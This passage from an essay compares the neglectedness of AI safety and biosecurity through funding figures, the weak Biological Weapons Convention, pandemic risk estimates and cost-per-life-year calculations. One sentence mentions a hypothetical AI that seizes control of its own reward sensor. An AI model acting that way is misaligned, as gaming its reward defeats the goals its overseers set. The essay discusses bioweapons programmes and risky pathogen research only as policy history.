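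Lewis's 2020 profile for 80,000 Hours reported that 183 of the 197 eligible states had ratified the treaty, which had no system for verifying compliance and no mechanism for enforcing it. He put its staff at about three full-time employees and its budget below that of a typical McDonald's restaurant. Many members did not pay what they owed. The 2017 meeting took place only because some states had overpaid, and the 2018 meeting ended a day early for lack of money. Decisions needed unanimity, and one state's opposition had prevented agreement at a major review conference.

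The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran the largest known biological weapons programme, Biopreparat. It employed tens of thousands of people in a network of secret facilities and spent billions at its height. It allegedly produced plague, smallpox and anthrax on an industrial scale and engineered pathogens to resist treatment. Lewis wrote that other countries that signed the convention were also widely suspected of violating it.

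The members set up a working group in December 2022 to look for ways to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification, but the group also needed consensus. 80,000 Hours still lists strengthening international commitments against biological weapons among useful things to work on.

Neglectedness measures effort, and signing a treaty can take very little, so 183 ratifications were not evidence to a funder that the problem was in hand. The treaty's secretariat had three staff, which scores about 11 points on the rubric's staff scale, more than AI safety scored in 2014. That score exaggerates the neglect, since diplomats, defence ministries and intelligence agencies also watch for biological weapons. But the secretariat was thousands of times smaller than the weapons programme that one member hid.

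The treaty may still do a lot of good for its size. 80,000 Hours thinks that efforts to eliminate state weapons programmes have probably reduced the number of potential attackers. If so, the remaining danger is smaller, which lowers the problem's importance but doesn't change its neglectedness. The treaty body's shortage of money could also make it a good opportunity for a donor, and Lewis thought this was perhaps its easiest problem to fix. But more staff would not give it the power to inspect laboratories, which its members would have to grant.

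The convention also does little about people who do not work for a government. Lewis expected the danger to come first from highly capable groups such as states, and to shift towards less capable ones as the technology spread. Governments rely on oversight of research to guard against individuals and careless laboratories, and its record is mixed. Fouchier's H5N1 experiments passed their institutional checks and initially had funding from the National Institutes of Health. People raised concerns only after the results were known.

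Another team built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The researchers had sought approval from the authorities, and later reported that officials may not have fully appreciated the need to regulate the work. Horsepox was not on the government's list of controlled agents, and synthesising a virus was not among the seven types of dangerous experiment that the Fink Committee had identified with Sloan's support.

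### Matching the danger to the money

The rule that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem is hard to apply in biosecurity, because the most likely pandemics and the most destructive ones have different causes. A 2008 survey of people who study catastrophic risks, which Lewis quotes, gave these median estimates of the chance of each event before 2100:

| Worst single pandemic of each kind | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
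|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 2% |

These estimates are weak evidence, because the respondents had no training in making such forecasts and people worried about these risks may have been more likely to answer. But which kind of pandemic seems the greater risk depends on how the problem is defined. The respondents judged natural pandemics twice as likely as engineered ones to kill a million people, but engineered pandemics 40 times as likely to cause extinction.

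Someone scoring neglectedness can compare the harm from all pandemics with all the money spent on pandemics, or the harm from worst-case pandemics with the money that helps against those. Comparing the harm of extinction with the whole federal pandemic budget makes worst-case pandemics look less neglected than they are, because it counts money that doesn't help against them.

Lewis attempted the second comparison with his estimate of about $1 billion a year. According to 80,000 Hours, most of that money pays for work that is unusually useful against catastrophic risks but doesn't explicitly target them. Lewis's rough threshold for a pandemic that might threaten civilization was the death of 10% of humanity. The 1918 flu killed 2.5% to 5%, and COVID-19 far less. Someone with a lower threshold would count more of the ordinary health budget as relevant, but would also have to include less severe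 disasters when assessing the problem's importance.

In a question session recorded in *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, someone asked Open Philanthropy's Zabel (2018) how neglected biosecurity was compared with AI safety. She replied that biosecurity had far more money and people, but that the relevant question was how much of their work bore on catastrophic biological risks. Her team's early inquiries had found some areas that mattered mostly for those risks and looked quite neglected, though she acknowledged that this was an impression not backed by numbers.

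### How far ordinary health work helps

*New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*, from the donor adviser Founders Pledge, argues that worst-case pandemics are neglected despite the large budgets. It found that most government health security spending does not target the most extreme scenarios. A former senior US official told Founders Pledge's researcher that without philanthropists, this work was "not going to get funded". 80,000 Hours cites a 2024 estimate that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating outbreaks, with work on the most catastrophic pandemics especially neglected. Founders Pledge relied heavily on interviews with specialists, including Inglesby, and runs a fund that supports this kind of work, so it is not a disinterested outsider.

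The main reply is that money can help against a danger without targeting it. Disease surveillance detects large outbreaks as well as small ones, and broad-spectrum vaccines would help against many pathogens, whoever made them. Lewis added that governments have reason to prevent a pandemic that would kill a large part of the population, even if they give no special weight to future generations.

Ordinary preparedness received billions but may also have been underfunded by ordinary standards. Lewis quoted a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9–3.4 billion on joint human and animal health programmes would make pandemics 20% less likely and earn a return of 14–49% a year. He thought this was optimistic, but that the true return was probably not poor.

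Two projects that Open Philanthropy considered show how much the overlap varies. It funded an attempt to make a universal flu vaccine, which would save lives every winter as well as in a pandemic. It also looked at antiviral drugs that block the proteins a virus uses to fold its own proteins. Their side effects would make them a bad treatment for a cold, but they might be worthwhile for someone with a deadly new infection. Health agencies have much less reason to develop these drugs than a universal flu vaccine, and Zabel suggested looking for gaps among things useful only in a terrible emergency.

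Medicine may also help least against the most dangerous pathogens. 80,000 Hours cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who argues that advances in biology could be used to get around vaccines and other biological defences. He therefore puts more hope in physical protection, such as good masks, which block even new pathogens.

If the $5.1 billion outside the dedicated programmes also reduces the risk, a lower solvability score has to offset some of the 2.1 points that biosecurity gains on the rubric from the narrow count. If each of those dollars is a tenth as useful against worst-case pandemics as a dedicated dollar, the $5.1 billion counts as about $508 million, for an effective total of $986 million. Adding another $478 million would raise that total by 48%. With logarithmic returns, this would achieve 57% as much as doubling the total, so solvability falls by half a point.

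| Usefulness of the other $5.1 billion, per dollar | Rise in neglectedness | Fall in solvability | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0 | +2.1 |
| One tenth of a dedicated dollar | 2.1 | 0.5 | +1.6 |
| Half | 2.1 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| The same | 2.1 | 1.8 | +0.3 |

The rows of this table range from the view that general health spending barely reduces the worst risks, at the top, to the view that it helps a great deal, at the bottom. The budget figures can't show which view is right. Even the top row counts all the dedicated money as helping against worst-case pandemics, although some of it pays for anthrax detectors, which don't help against them.

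Lewis's practical advice avoids some of the difficulty. He compared adding money to biosecurity as a whole to buying a stock market index, and thought a longtermist could do better by steering existing programmes towards the worst risks. This resembles GiveWell's 2014 case for advocacy, and it treats the large existing budget as a resource.

### One donor's influence

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher, worried in 2019 that one donor, Open Philanthropy, was steering the field toward the wrong risks. Neglectedness reasoning can have this effect because a funder that looks for areas nobody else pays for will often become the largest funder there, which gives researchers a strong incentive to study what that funder fears. If the funder has misjudged the danger, few other donors will be paying for work that could correct the mistake.

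Some people in the field had already raised a related objection with Open Philanthropy. Zabel reported in 2018 that they feared speculative concerns would draw money and attention away from people who were suffering now, which she called a reasonable fear. She also worried about Open Philanthropy's influence. It had just accepted six people for a programme that paid for graduate study and internships, and others might take the grants as a strong endorsement of career paths that her team did not yet understand.

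Open Philanthropy could influence what a small number of specialists chose to work on, though it could hardly have diverted much of a federal budget worth billions. Zabel mentioned that the journal *Health Security* had devoted a special issue to catastrophic biological risks and received many submissions. Whether this influence distorted the field depends on what the field should have been studying. If Zabel was right in 2017 that a shortage of money had pushed researchers towards small outbreaks and attacks, Open Philanthropy was partly reversing that shift. The dispute is about how likely the worst pandemics are, which counting grants cannot settle.

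### What COVID-19 showed

COVID-19 tested general preparedness in the United States, which had spent billions of dollars a year on biodefence. Countries worldwide have recorded about seven million deaths from the disease, and many estimates of the true toll are far higher. Early in the pandemic, shortages of protective equipment forced many people to work in dangerous conditions.

The programmes meant to prevent such shortages had been losing money. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's funding for public health, prevention and emergency preparedness fell between 2011 and 2020. The Hospital Preparedness Program, the only federal source of funding for preparing the healthcare system, shrank consistently from 2003 to 2018. Research did better,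 and vaccines reached the public within about a year of the first reported cases. This supports the view that ordinary medical science helps against new threats. In 2018 Zabel's colleagues had found no obvious scientific barrier to making vaccines very quickly.

The pandemic was much milder than the ones longtermists fear most, and Lewis thought it very unlikely to threaten extinction. A country that runs out of masks in a milder pandemic would probably run out in a more severe one. But the shortages do not show how much a dollar spent preparing for worst-case pandemics achieves compared with a dollar spent on hospitals, since both kinds of preparation would have helped.

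The disaster did not end the neglect, despite substantial spending. *Follow the money* (Robertson, Graeden and colleagues, 2024) counted more than $165 billion in international funding for preparedness and capacity-building in data covering 2016 to 2022. Yet by December 2021 Congress was considering cuts to a Pentagon programme that helps other countries reduce biological threats, according to Roll Call's *Congress is weighing cuts to the Pentagon disease-fighting budget* (2021). That year 178 countries scored 50 or less out of 100 for biosecurity and biosafety in an index that Inglesby's centre helped to produce.

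In 2023 Jason Matheny, who had led White House policy on technology and national security, told Founders Pledge that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were tired of funding the subject. Inglesby saw the same fatigue in government, and even less interest in threats bigger than COVID-19. Traditional foundations had also grown tired of the subject. Olsiewski had described a similar loss of interest after the anthrax letters of 2001.

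In July 2026, ASPR (2026), the US federal agency for health emergencies, projected that vaccines, drugs and other medical defences would need $66.9 billion over five years and that funding would still fall $33.5 billion short. ASPR did not account for competing priorities, so the estimate is closer to a wish list than to a measure of what the money would achieve.

Reusable respirators would protect against any airborne pathogen, but 80,000 Hours says that many countries still have inadequate stockpiles of protective equipment. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a respirator could last 20 years in storage. If the price fell to $10, that would cost 50 cents per person per year, or about $170 million a year for the whole US population. This is less than 2% of the $10 billion he said the country spends annually on missile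 defence. That such an inexpensive gap remains suggests that governments can spend heavily on biosecurity and still seriously neglect worst-case pandemics.

### Counting AI safety by the same rule

Totals for AI can also be broad or narrow. AI Impacts' figure of $6.56 million for 2016 is narrow, since it includes safety researchers inside companies but not mainstream computer science.

The company researchers belong in the total because their job was to reduce the risk. There is a case for discounting some of their work, since a company also has commercial reasons to want its products to behave well and may direct its safety staff towards faults that annoy customers. The case for counting the rest of the company's budget is weaker, because OpenAI also worked on making AI more capable, which could bring the danger closer.

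Ordinary reliability research is harder to classify. In 2015 GiveWell's examples of useful safety research included getting systems to recognise when their predictions might be badly wrong, and an engineer with no interest in catastrophe might work on that too. But reliability does not help when a system competently pursues the wrong goal, as in Karnofsky's example of a machine that seizes control of its own reward sensor. The direct-effort rule accounts for reliability research in the solvability score, and general vaccine research should be treated the same way in biosecurity.

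Applying different rules to the two fields changes the result considerably. Suppose a scorer counted the whole $1 billion that OpenAI's funders had committed, spread over ten years. AI safety spending in 2016 would rise to about $107 million, and its neglectedness score would fall from 8.4 to 5.9. The table shows AI safety's lead over biosecurity on each combination, assuming that biodefence spending was the same in 2016 as in 2012:

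| | All civilian biodefence | Dedicated biodefence only |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit AI safety work only | 5.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Explicit AI safety work and all of OpenAI's funding | 3.4 points | 1.3 points |

AI safety has its largest lead in neglectedness when it is counted narrowly and biodefence is counted broadly. Counting both fields narrowly reduces the lead to 3.7 points, and counting both broadly reduces it to 3.4, or less if the scorer adds other companies' AI research. AI safety was the more neglected field in every combination, but about two points of its largest lead came from counting the two fields differently.

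## Whether neglectedness was mistaken for the size of the risk

By every count of spending, AI safety was more neglected than biosecurity, but people can easily give that fact too much weight. They may read a list of the "most pressing" problems as a list of the greatest dangers. They may count neglectedness twice, in its own score and again as a reason to call a problem important or tractable. Or they may decide a comparison on a rough spending figure, even though the sizes of the risks are much less certain. If people made any of these mistakes, there should be evidence of it in what 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy published.

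### What "most pressing" means

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes the list as issues where additional people can have the greatest positive impact. On the list itself, 80,000 Hours adds that this depends on how society already allocates its effort, and that it would have to lower these problems' rank if working on them were common sense. A list that ranked problems only by how dangerous they are would not need to change until the extra work had made the world safer.

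The entries support the same conclusion. Two of the three areas that 80,000 Hours recommended in 2016 were researching which problems deserve priority and promoting effective altruism, neither of which is a danger. The current list also includes using AI to improve humanity's decisions.

The titles were less precise than the text. Effective Altruism Concepts cites the 2016 ranking as "What are the biggest problems in the world?" An older chapter of the career guide, 80,000 Hours' *The world's biggest problems*, also uses "biggest", though its text explains that the most pressing problems are those where people can have the greatest impact. The later version, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, replaces "biggest" with "most pressing". But the current list still ends with a link to a page about working on "the world's biggest challenge".

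Someone who read only the titles could easily mistake the ranking for an order of danger, but it is harder to show that anyone did. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026), a reprint for a new audience, kept the opening explanation that the problems are large, neglected and solvable, though this is only one case.

A higher rank for engineered pandemics than for climate change doesn't reveal which danger 80,000 Hours considers greater. 80,000 Hours says that preventing engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, a 500th of what climate change receives. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, the next dollar would do more good on engineered pandemics even if climate change were 400 times as important. *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?*, also from 80,000 Hours, similarly says that the size of an issue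 and the resources it receives do not perfectly line up.

Open Philanthropy's early 2015 spreadsheet left less room for confusion because it rated risk and opportunities in separate columns.

### Counting the same fact twice

In January 2016, a few months before 80,000 Hours launched its first biosecurity profile, Wiblin explained how a cause's neglect can raise its scores for importance and tractability as well as neglectedness (*The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, 2016). A neglected cause may score well on importance because a problem stays serious when nobody deals with it, and on tractability because nobody has tried the most promising approaches. Wiblin had seen evaluations in which the same observation was counted several times, so that most of the case for a cause rested on its neglect.

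His remedy was to rate each criterion while holding the others fixed. A scorer would ask how important and how tractable a problem would be if nobody were working on it, and would have to do the same for every cause in the comparison.

When 80,000 Hours first ranked AI at the top, its solvability rating was still qualitative, so a scorer could have raised it because little work had been done. The definition that replaced it in February 2017 makes this harder. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources for an easy problem might cut its damage by 10–100%, while doubling them for a hard one might solve only another 1%. Doubling the resources costs less in a field that has few, but the neglectedness score already reflects that. If a scorer also adds 2 points to solvability because the easy work remains undone, the field looks ten times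 as promising as it should. Without the original table of scores, nobody outside 80,000 Hours can tell whether any scorer did this in 2016.

Open Philanthropy used the lack of expert engagement with AI risk in two ways. Karnofsky took it as a sign that the field was neglected. He also stopped treating the experts' silence as a sign that they had good counterarguments, which made the danger look more credible. This second use removed an objection rather than adding a reason, so it was not quite double counting. His reasons for thinking AI important were the possible scale of its effects and the chance that it would arrive within 20 years.

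His case for tractability came closer to the mistake. He argued that even a failed project would help by increasing the number of skilled people thinking about AI risk. That benefit is largest when there are few such people, so the argument partly repeats the case for neglectedness. But this was his fallback argument, and his two main reasons for calling the cause tractable did not depend on how few people were working on it.

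### Certain about money, uncertain about risk

Estimates of biodefence spending in 2012 differ by a factor of 12, depending on which programmes count. Estimates of the risk differ far more. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used three methods to estimate the chance of human extinction from biological threats in the next century, and their results range from 0.00016% to 2%, a factor of 12,500.

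A scorer who finds the two risks too uncertain to compare may call both very large and move on to spending, which amounts to assuming that the problems are equally important. 80,000 Hours' written summaries can be read this way, since they call the scale of both AI and biosecurity "very large" and then give spending figures in dollars. But Koehler said that such estimates did not drive the organization's views, so the presentation may be more at fault than the ranking.

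*ITN 201*, a 2025 essay by the forum writer Lizka, warns of "conclusion-laundering", in which a rough calculation can turn its author's opinion into a number without adding any independent evidence. The more guesses the calculation multiplies, the larger the combined error may be, especially if a single bias pushes several of them in the same direction. Lizka recommends changing the inputs to see whether the answer still holds, and checking it by a completely different method.

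Open Philanthropy did not set its priorities by low spending alone. It put biosecurity first in early 2015 and moved towards AI while the spending gap was narrowing. Mistaking neglectedness for the size of the risk may be more common in ordinary discussion. Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023) argued in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* that a crowded problem can contain solutions that hardly anyone is working on. A commenter on the essay thought that effective altruists sometimes dismiss whole categories of problem because they assume that most of the proposed solutions are already well funded or not worth much. For example, someone who dismissed biosecurity because of the federal budget would have overlooked reusable respirators, which many countries still lack.

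### AI's lead at equal spending

Funders and advisers can reply that they kept the criteria separate and thought AI the greater risk for reasons other than neglectedness. Much of the record supports them. Karnofsky had called AI an outlier in importance, and Zabel and Lewis, who both worked on biological risks, had judged AI the greater risk. 80,000 Hours now begins its explanation by saying that advanced AI might be the most consequential development in history and could arrive soon, and mentions neglectedness only after that.

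Those separate grounds are enough to put AI first only if they support a large enough difference in risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord used his own judgement to put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics.

Suppose AI safety receives $10 million a year and biosecurity $1 billion, roughly the hundredfold gap in the figures behind 80,000 Hours' scores. Suppose also that doubling spending on either would remove 1% of the risk.

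| | AI | Engineered pandemics | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate of the risk | 10% | 3.3% | 3 times |
| Risk removed by a doubling, in percentage points | 0.1 | 0.033 | 3 times |
| Risk removed per $1 million at current spending | 0.01 | 0.000033 | 300 times |
| Risk removed per $1 million if each receives $1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.000033 | 3 times |

At equal spending, AI still comes first, but its lead falls from a factor of 300 to 3. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the lead falls from 5 points to 1, well within the range 80,000 Hours considers close. Someone who accepts Ord's figures can therefore rank AI first without considering neglectedness, but would need to consider it to be confident in that ranking.

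People who think AI less dangerous than Ord does may need neglectedness even to put AI first. The next table keeps his estimate for engineered pandemics and varies the one for AI:

| Risk from AI | Better use of a dollar with the hundredfold gap | Better use of a dollar at equal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI, by a factor of 300 | AI, by a factor of 3 |
| 3.3% | AI, by a factor of 100 | Level |
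| 1% | AI, by a factor of 30 | Biosecurity, by a factor of 3.3 |
| 0.1% | AI, by a factor of 3 | Biosecurity, by a factor of 33 |
| 0.033% | Level | Biosecurity, by a factor of 100 |

Anyone who puts the risk from AI between 0.033% and 3.3% could correctly give it priority over engineered pandemics solely because of the spending gap, while believing that the pandemics are up to 100 times as dangerous.

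The spending gap may be overstated. If only a tenth of the $1 billion helps against engineered pandemics, biosecurity is ten times as neglected as the first table assumes, and AI's lead at current spending falls to a factor of 30. Its lead at equal spending remains a factor of 3, because that comparison doesn't depend on current spending.

Neglect may also have affected the risk estimates, because a forecast of catastrophe normally takes account of what people are doing to prevent it. Suppose that past work on biosecurity has halved the risk from engineered pandemics, from 1 in 15 to 1 in 30, while past work on AI has made no difference. AI would appear three times as important as pandemics at current risk levels, but only 1.5 times as important if a scorer followed Wiblin's advice and asked how important each problem would be without any effort. Past work on pandemics would therefore have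 doubled AI's apparent lead. The value of the next dollar would be the same under either method, because removing 1% of a 1 in 30 risk is equivalent to removing 0.5% of a 1 in 15 risk.

Spending figures can still be good evidence of where a dollar does more good, even when the risks are very uncertain. Suppose someone's best guess is that AI is three times as great a risk as engineered pandemics, and they think there is about a two in three chance that this ratio is right to within a factor of 30. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they should be about 63% confident that a dollar does more good on AI when spending on the two is equal. If biosecurity receives a hundred times as much as AI safety, their confidence should rise to about 95%. They can therefore reasonably let the spending gap decide where to give if they have considered how wrong their risk estimates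 could be, but not if they have simply assumed that the risks are equal.

Ord uses the risk ranking differently, to decide how money should be divided. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on the book, quotes his view that the world should ideally fund each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk, if all risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. This follows if returns to spending are logarithmic. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the risk divided by the spending on it, so it is equal across risks only when spending is proportional to risk.

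Ord put the total risk at about one in six. If money were divided in proportion to his risk estimates, AI would receive roughly 60% and engineered pandemics 20%. With biosecurity at $1 billion a year, AI would remain the better use of the next dollar until it received $3 billion a year. The risk ranking indicates how a sensible world would divide its money, but the priority ranking also depends on current spending, because it shows where the shortfall is largest today.

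The notes describe two problems with this rule. First, spending is a poor measure of effort, since two $1 million projects may achieve very different amounts. Second, if nobody knows which risk is more tractable, some of the money should probably go to finding out.

### When others have good reason to stay away

Equal tractability was only an assumption, and the lack of other funders may be evidence against it. More generally, the usual argument for diminishing returns assumes that people take the best opportunities first. If people choose that well, they should also enter the best fields first, so a crowded field would be a promising one.

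People choose between projects in a field more carefully than they choose between fields. A virologist may compare ten possible experiments on influenza without considering a career in AI safety. Foundations do much the same, as GiveWell complained in 2012. Returns can diminish even if people choose their projects at random, because they will take some of the best projects by chance and leave fewer for a more discerning newcomer.

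A good reason for neglect would also have to be very strong to cancel a 300-fold lead. With logarithmic returns, a problem that is a tenth as tractable as another needs ten doublings of its budget to make the progress that the other makes with one. Ten doublings multiply the budget by about 1,000. Lizka considers even a tenfold gap in tractability very unusual. A problem that was a 300th as tractable would need 300 doublings, more than all the money in the world could pay for.

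On these figures, AI safety falls behind biosecurity only if the work is close to useless, a possibility Karnofsky had once taken seriously. But a funder who is 90% sure that the work is useless should still value it at a tenth of the original estimate, which cuts AI safety's lead from a factor of 300 to 30. At equal spending, the same doubt would put biosecurity ahead by a factor of 3.3. Doubts about tractability therefore matter much more once the spending gap has closed.

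### Young fields and uneven returns

Returns may increase at first in a new field, because someone has to train researchers, start organisations and work out which questions are worth asking before later money can do much good. If progress in a young field grows with the square of its budget, the next dollar does twice as much good at $10 million a year as at $5 million. Of two such fields otherwise alike, a small donor should choose the one with more money, which is the opposite of what neglectedness would suggest.

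A large funder can avoid this problem by judging its whole programme instead of its next dollar. If it can fund the field from the early stage until it becomes productive, the later benefits count in favour of starting. Open Philanthropy's decisions to wait in early 2015 and to start building the field in 2016 fit this pattern. A donor with $10,000 would have had more reason to keep waiting.

Work on some problems brings little benefit until it is complete. An AI system whose goals are nearly right might still cause a catastrophe, and a disease that doctors have nearly eradicated can return. For such problems, as in the example of the $1 billion drug, past spending is irrelevant if everyone knows what a solution will cost.

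For most research, though, nobody knows the final cost. Suppose the cost is equally likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 billion and $10 billion. The second range is a hundred times as wide, so each dollar in it is a hundredth as likely to be the one that completes the work. Cotton-Barratt's model of research problems describes this situation, and it supports using neglectedness even when all the benefit comes when the work is finished, as long as the difficulty is very uncertain.

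Returns may also diminish at different rates in different fields. A large problem can offer so many good projects that early funders barely reduce the choice for those who follow. Biosecurity could be such a problem, since it ranges from vaccines and masks to treaties and laboratory oversight. On Ord's figures, the form of the returns changes AI's lead a great deal:

| Returns in both fields | Advantage from a hundredfold spending gap | AI's total lead |
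|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 times | 300 times |
| Square root | 10 times | 30 times |
| Constant | None | 3 times |

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft forum post, argues that much of the criticism applies only to intuitive versions of the three criteria. 80,000 Hours' definition of solvability does allow returns to diminish at different rates, because it is based on what doubling present spending would achieve. But funders rarely know what a doubling would achieve, so they tend to assume logarithmic returns for every field, and the objection applies to that assumption.

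Founders Pledge's researchers have tried to make the missing judgement more explicit. They first rank problems by dividing each one's importance by the resources it receives. They then consider everything else that affects tractability, such as political opposition, economic incentives and how much coordination is required, and ask whether problems differ enough on these factors to overturn the initial ranking. This method doesn't produce a total score, and it often doesn't produce a clear ranking either.

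How a funder defines the problem can also distort the result. Suppose a funder widens a cause to include related problems that are a thousand times as important but receive hardly any money. Importance rises by a factor of 1,000 and neglectedness barely changes. If the funder assumes that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, the cause looks ten times as good as before, although the next dollar will go to the same work. Lizka calls this the "cause-stuffing pump" and thinks it can happen by accident when someone compares a narrow problem with a broad one.

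People could make this error about AI safety. Lizka doubts that any amount of technical research could reduce the danger from rogue AI to nearly zero, because some of the danger depends on what governments and companies do. If technical research could address only a third of the 1 in 10 risk that Ord assigns to AI, that third would be 1 in 30, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. AI would then no longer rank above pandemics if spending on the two were equal. A fair comparison would reduce the pandemic figure in the same way, since vaccines cannot stop a state from building weapons.

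### Estimating the benefit directly

A funder who can estimate what a grant will achieve may not need to consider importance, neglectedness and tractability. Dickens (2016) argued in *Evaluation Frameworks* that these criteria matter only as a proxy for the good that an extra dollar will do. People also fund particular projects rather than causes, and he thought that once a donor knows enough about a project, it is better to estimate its benefit directly and adjust for the strength of the evidence. When he chose a charity to support in 2015, he looked at what it had achieved, how good the evidence was, and whether new money would do as much as earlier money had.

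A reply on behalf of 80,000 Hours accepted this for established projects with a record of results, but defended using the criteria for new fields. It added that donors in effect fund organisations rather than projects, and organisations may switch projects, so it helps if the neighbouring opportunities are good too. It also said that a funder that stays within one cause builds up knowledge that improves its later grants, and gave this as a major reason why Open Philanthropy organised its work by cause.

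Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the direct method to biosecurity by considering a programme to bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. From the World Bank's estimate of $1.9–3.4 billion a year, they put the cost of a century of protection at about $250 billion. They assumed the programme would cut deaths from biological attacks by 20%, the World Bank's figure for the reduction in pandemics, but would cut the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everybody would probably try to make it resist medical defences.

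They calculated the cost of each year of life saved as:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the programme, N the number of events expected in a century, L the years of life lost in each event, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. They assumed that, without extinction, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, which they rounded down to 10¹⁶. With a 2% risk of extinction, the cost is $250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per life-year.

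The 2% figure comes from the 2008 survey that Lewis quoted, which also gave 0.05% for natural pandemics. The second method started from an official risk assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie adjusted it to include deliberate misuse and laboratories outside the United States, and got a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary.

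The third method extrapolated from past violence. In the records of chemical and biological terrorism, attacks become about three times rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold. Extending that pattern gives a 0.0014% chance that any one attack kills more than five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on that scale would cause human extinction. A similar calculation for wars gave a lower risk.

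| Type of event | Expected number per century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 1–10 people | 100 | $25–250 million |
| Attack that kills 100–1,000 | 10 | $2.5–25 million |
| Attack that kills 10,000–100,000 | 1 | $250,000–2.5 million |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.125–5 |
| Extinction, from research on dangerous pathogens | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–1,600 |
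| Extinction, from past terrorism and war | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–50 |

On all of these estimates, preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing smaller attacks. The comparison doesn't depend on the $250 billion, because the same programme reduces all the risks. Preventing extinction would also remain more cost-effective if the arbitrary figure were much lower. If only one pandemic in a million from dangerous research led to an existential catastrophe, the highest cost would rise from $1,600 to $160,000 per life-year, which is still less than the cost for any of the smaller attacks.

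The comparison with ordinary healthcare is less secure because it depends on how much future people count. With a discount rate of 5% a year, which gives distant generations very little weight, the survey's estimates imply a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year. Rich countries usually consider anything below $100,000 reasonable. The other two methods give $190,000 or more, so by those estimates healthcare is the better purchase.

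Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but did not find this reassuring. A very low estimate is likely to be too low if the method behind it might be wrong. If a model's estimate of a risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the true risk is 1%, then the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's estimate. They recommended more research on the risks before anyone spent large sums based on such unreliable evidence.

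The formula has no term for neglectedness and does not divide the benefit by what governments already spent on health security. Existing effort still affects the result through R. In 2014 only a third of countries reported meeting the international standards for health systems, so the programme had plenty left to do. If every country had already met them, the same $250 billion would have bought very little. Estimating R directly therefore requires a judgement about how much existing spending has left undone, rather than a count of that spending.

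That judgement can also reveal cheap opportunities in a field with a large budget. The secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts. Millett and Snyder-Beattie noted that even greatly increasing the number of people working on biological weapons risks would cost much less than improving health systems worldwide.

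The direct method works best when someone can say what the money would buy. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Matheny's estimate that a $1 billion system for deflecting asteroids would save a year of life for about $2.50. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and engineers can describe the system. Nobody had comparable information about AI safety. Wiblin noted that any framework also struggles to compare inventing something new, as AI safety researchers were trying to do, with expanding something that already exists, such as a health system.

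The formula's result for AI depends heavily on the missing figure, R, which is the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. With Ord's 10% risk and 10¹⁶ years of life at stake, the $10.5 million forecast for AI safety in 2017 would need to remove less than a ten-millionth of the risk to match the best biosecurity estimate of 12.5 cents per life-year. No experiment could detect an effect that small, or show whether the true effect was a hundred times larger or zero. A funder could therefore make either cause look better by choosing a slightly different value for R. Comparing how much money each field already receives at least starts from something measurable.

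## Where money and staff went, 2016 to 2026

Longtermist funding for AI safety has grown since 2016, but the grant figures do not show that this money was diverted from biosecurity. At Open Philanthropy, the main longtermist funder of both causes, biosecurity grants stayed roughly level while AI grants rose. AI safety has also become much less neglected. Which field is now more neglected depends on how much of the biosecurity budget counts as protection against the worst pandemics.

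### Grants to the two causes

When Karnofsky bet on AI in 2016, he committed mostly staff time, and biosecurity still received about as much money as AI in 2019. That year effective altruist donors gave an estimated $41 million to biosecurity and $40 million to AI, each about a tenth of the $416 million they gave to all causes. Open Philanthropy supplied $260 million of the $416 million.

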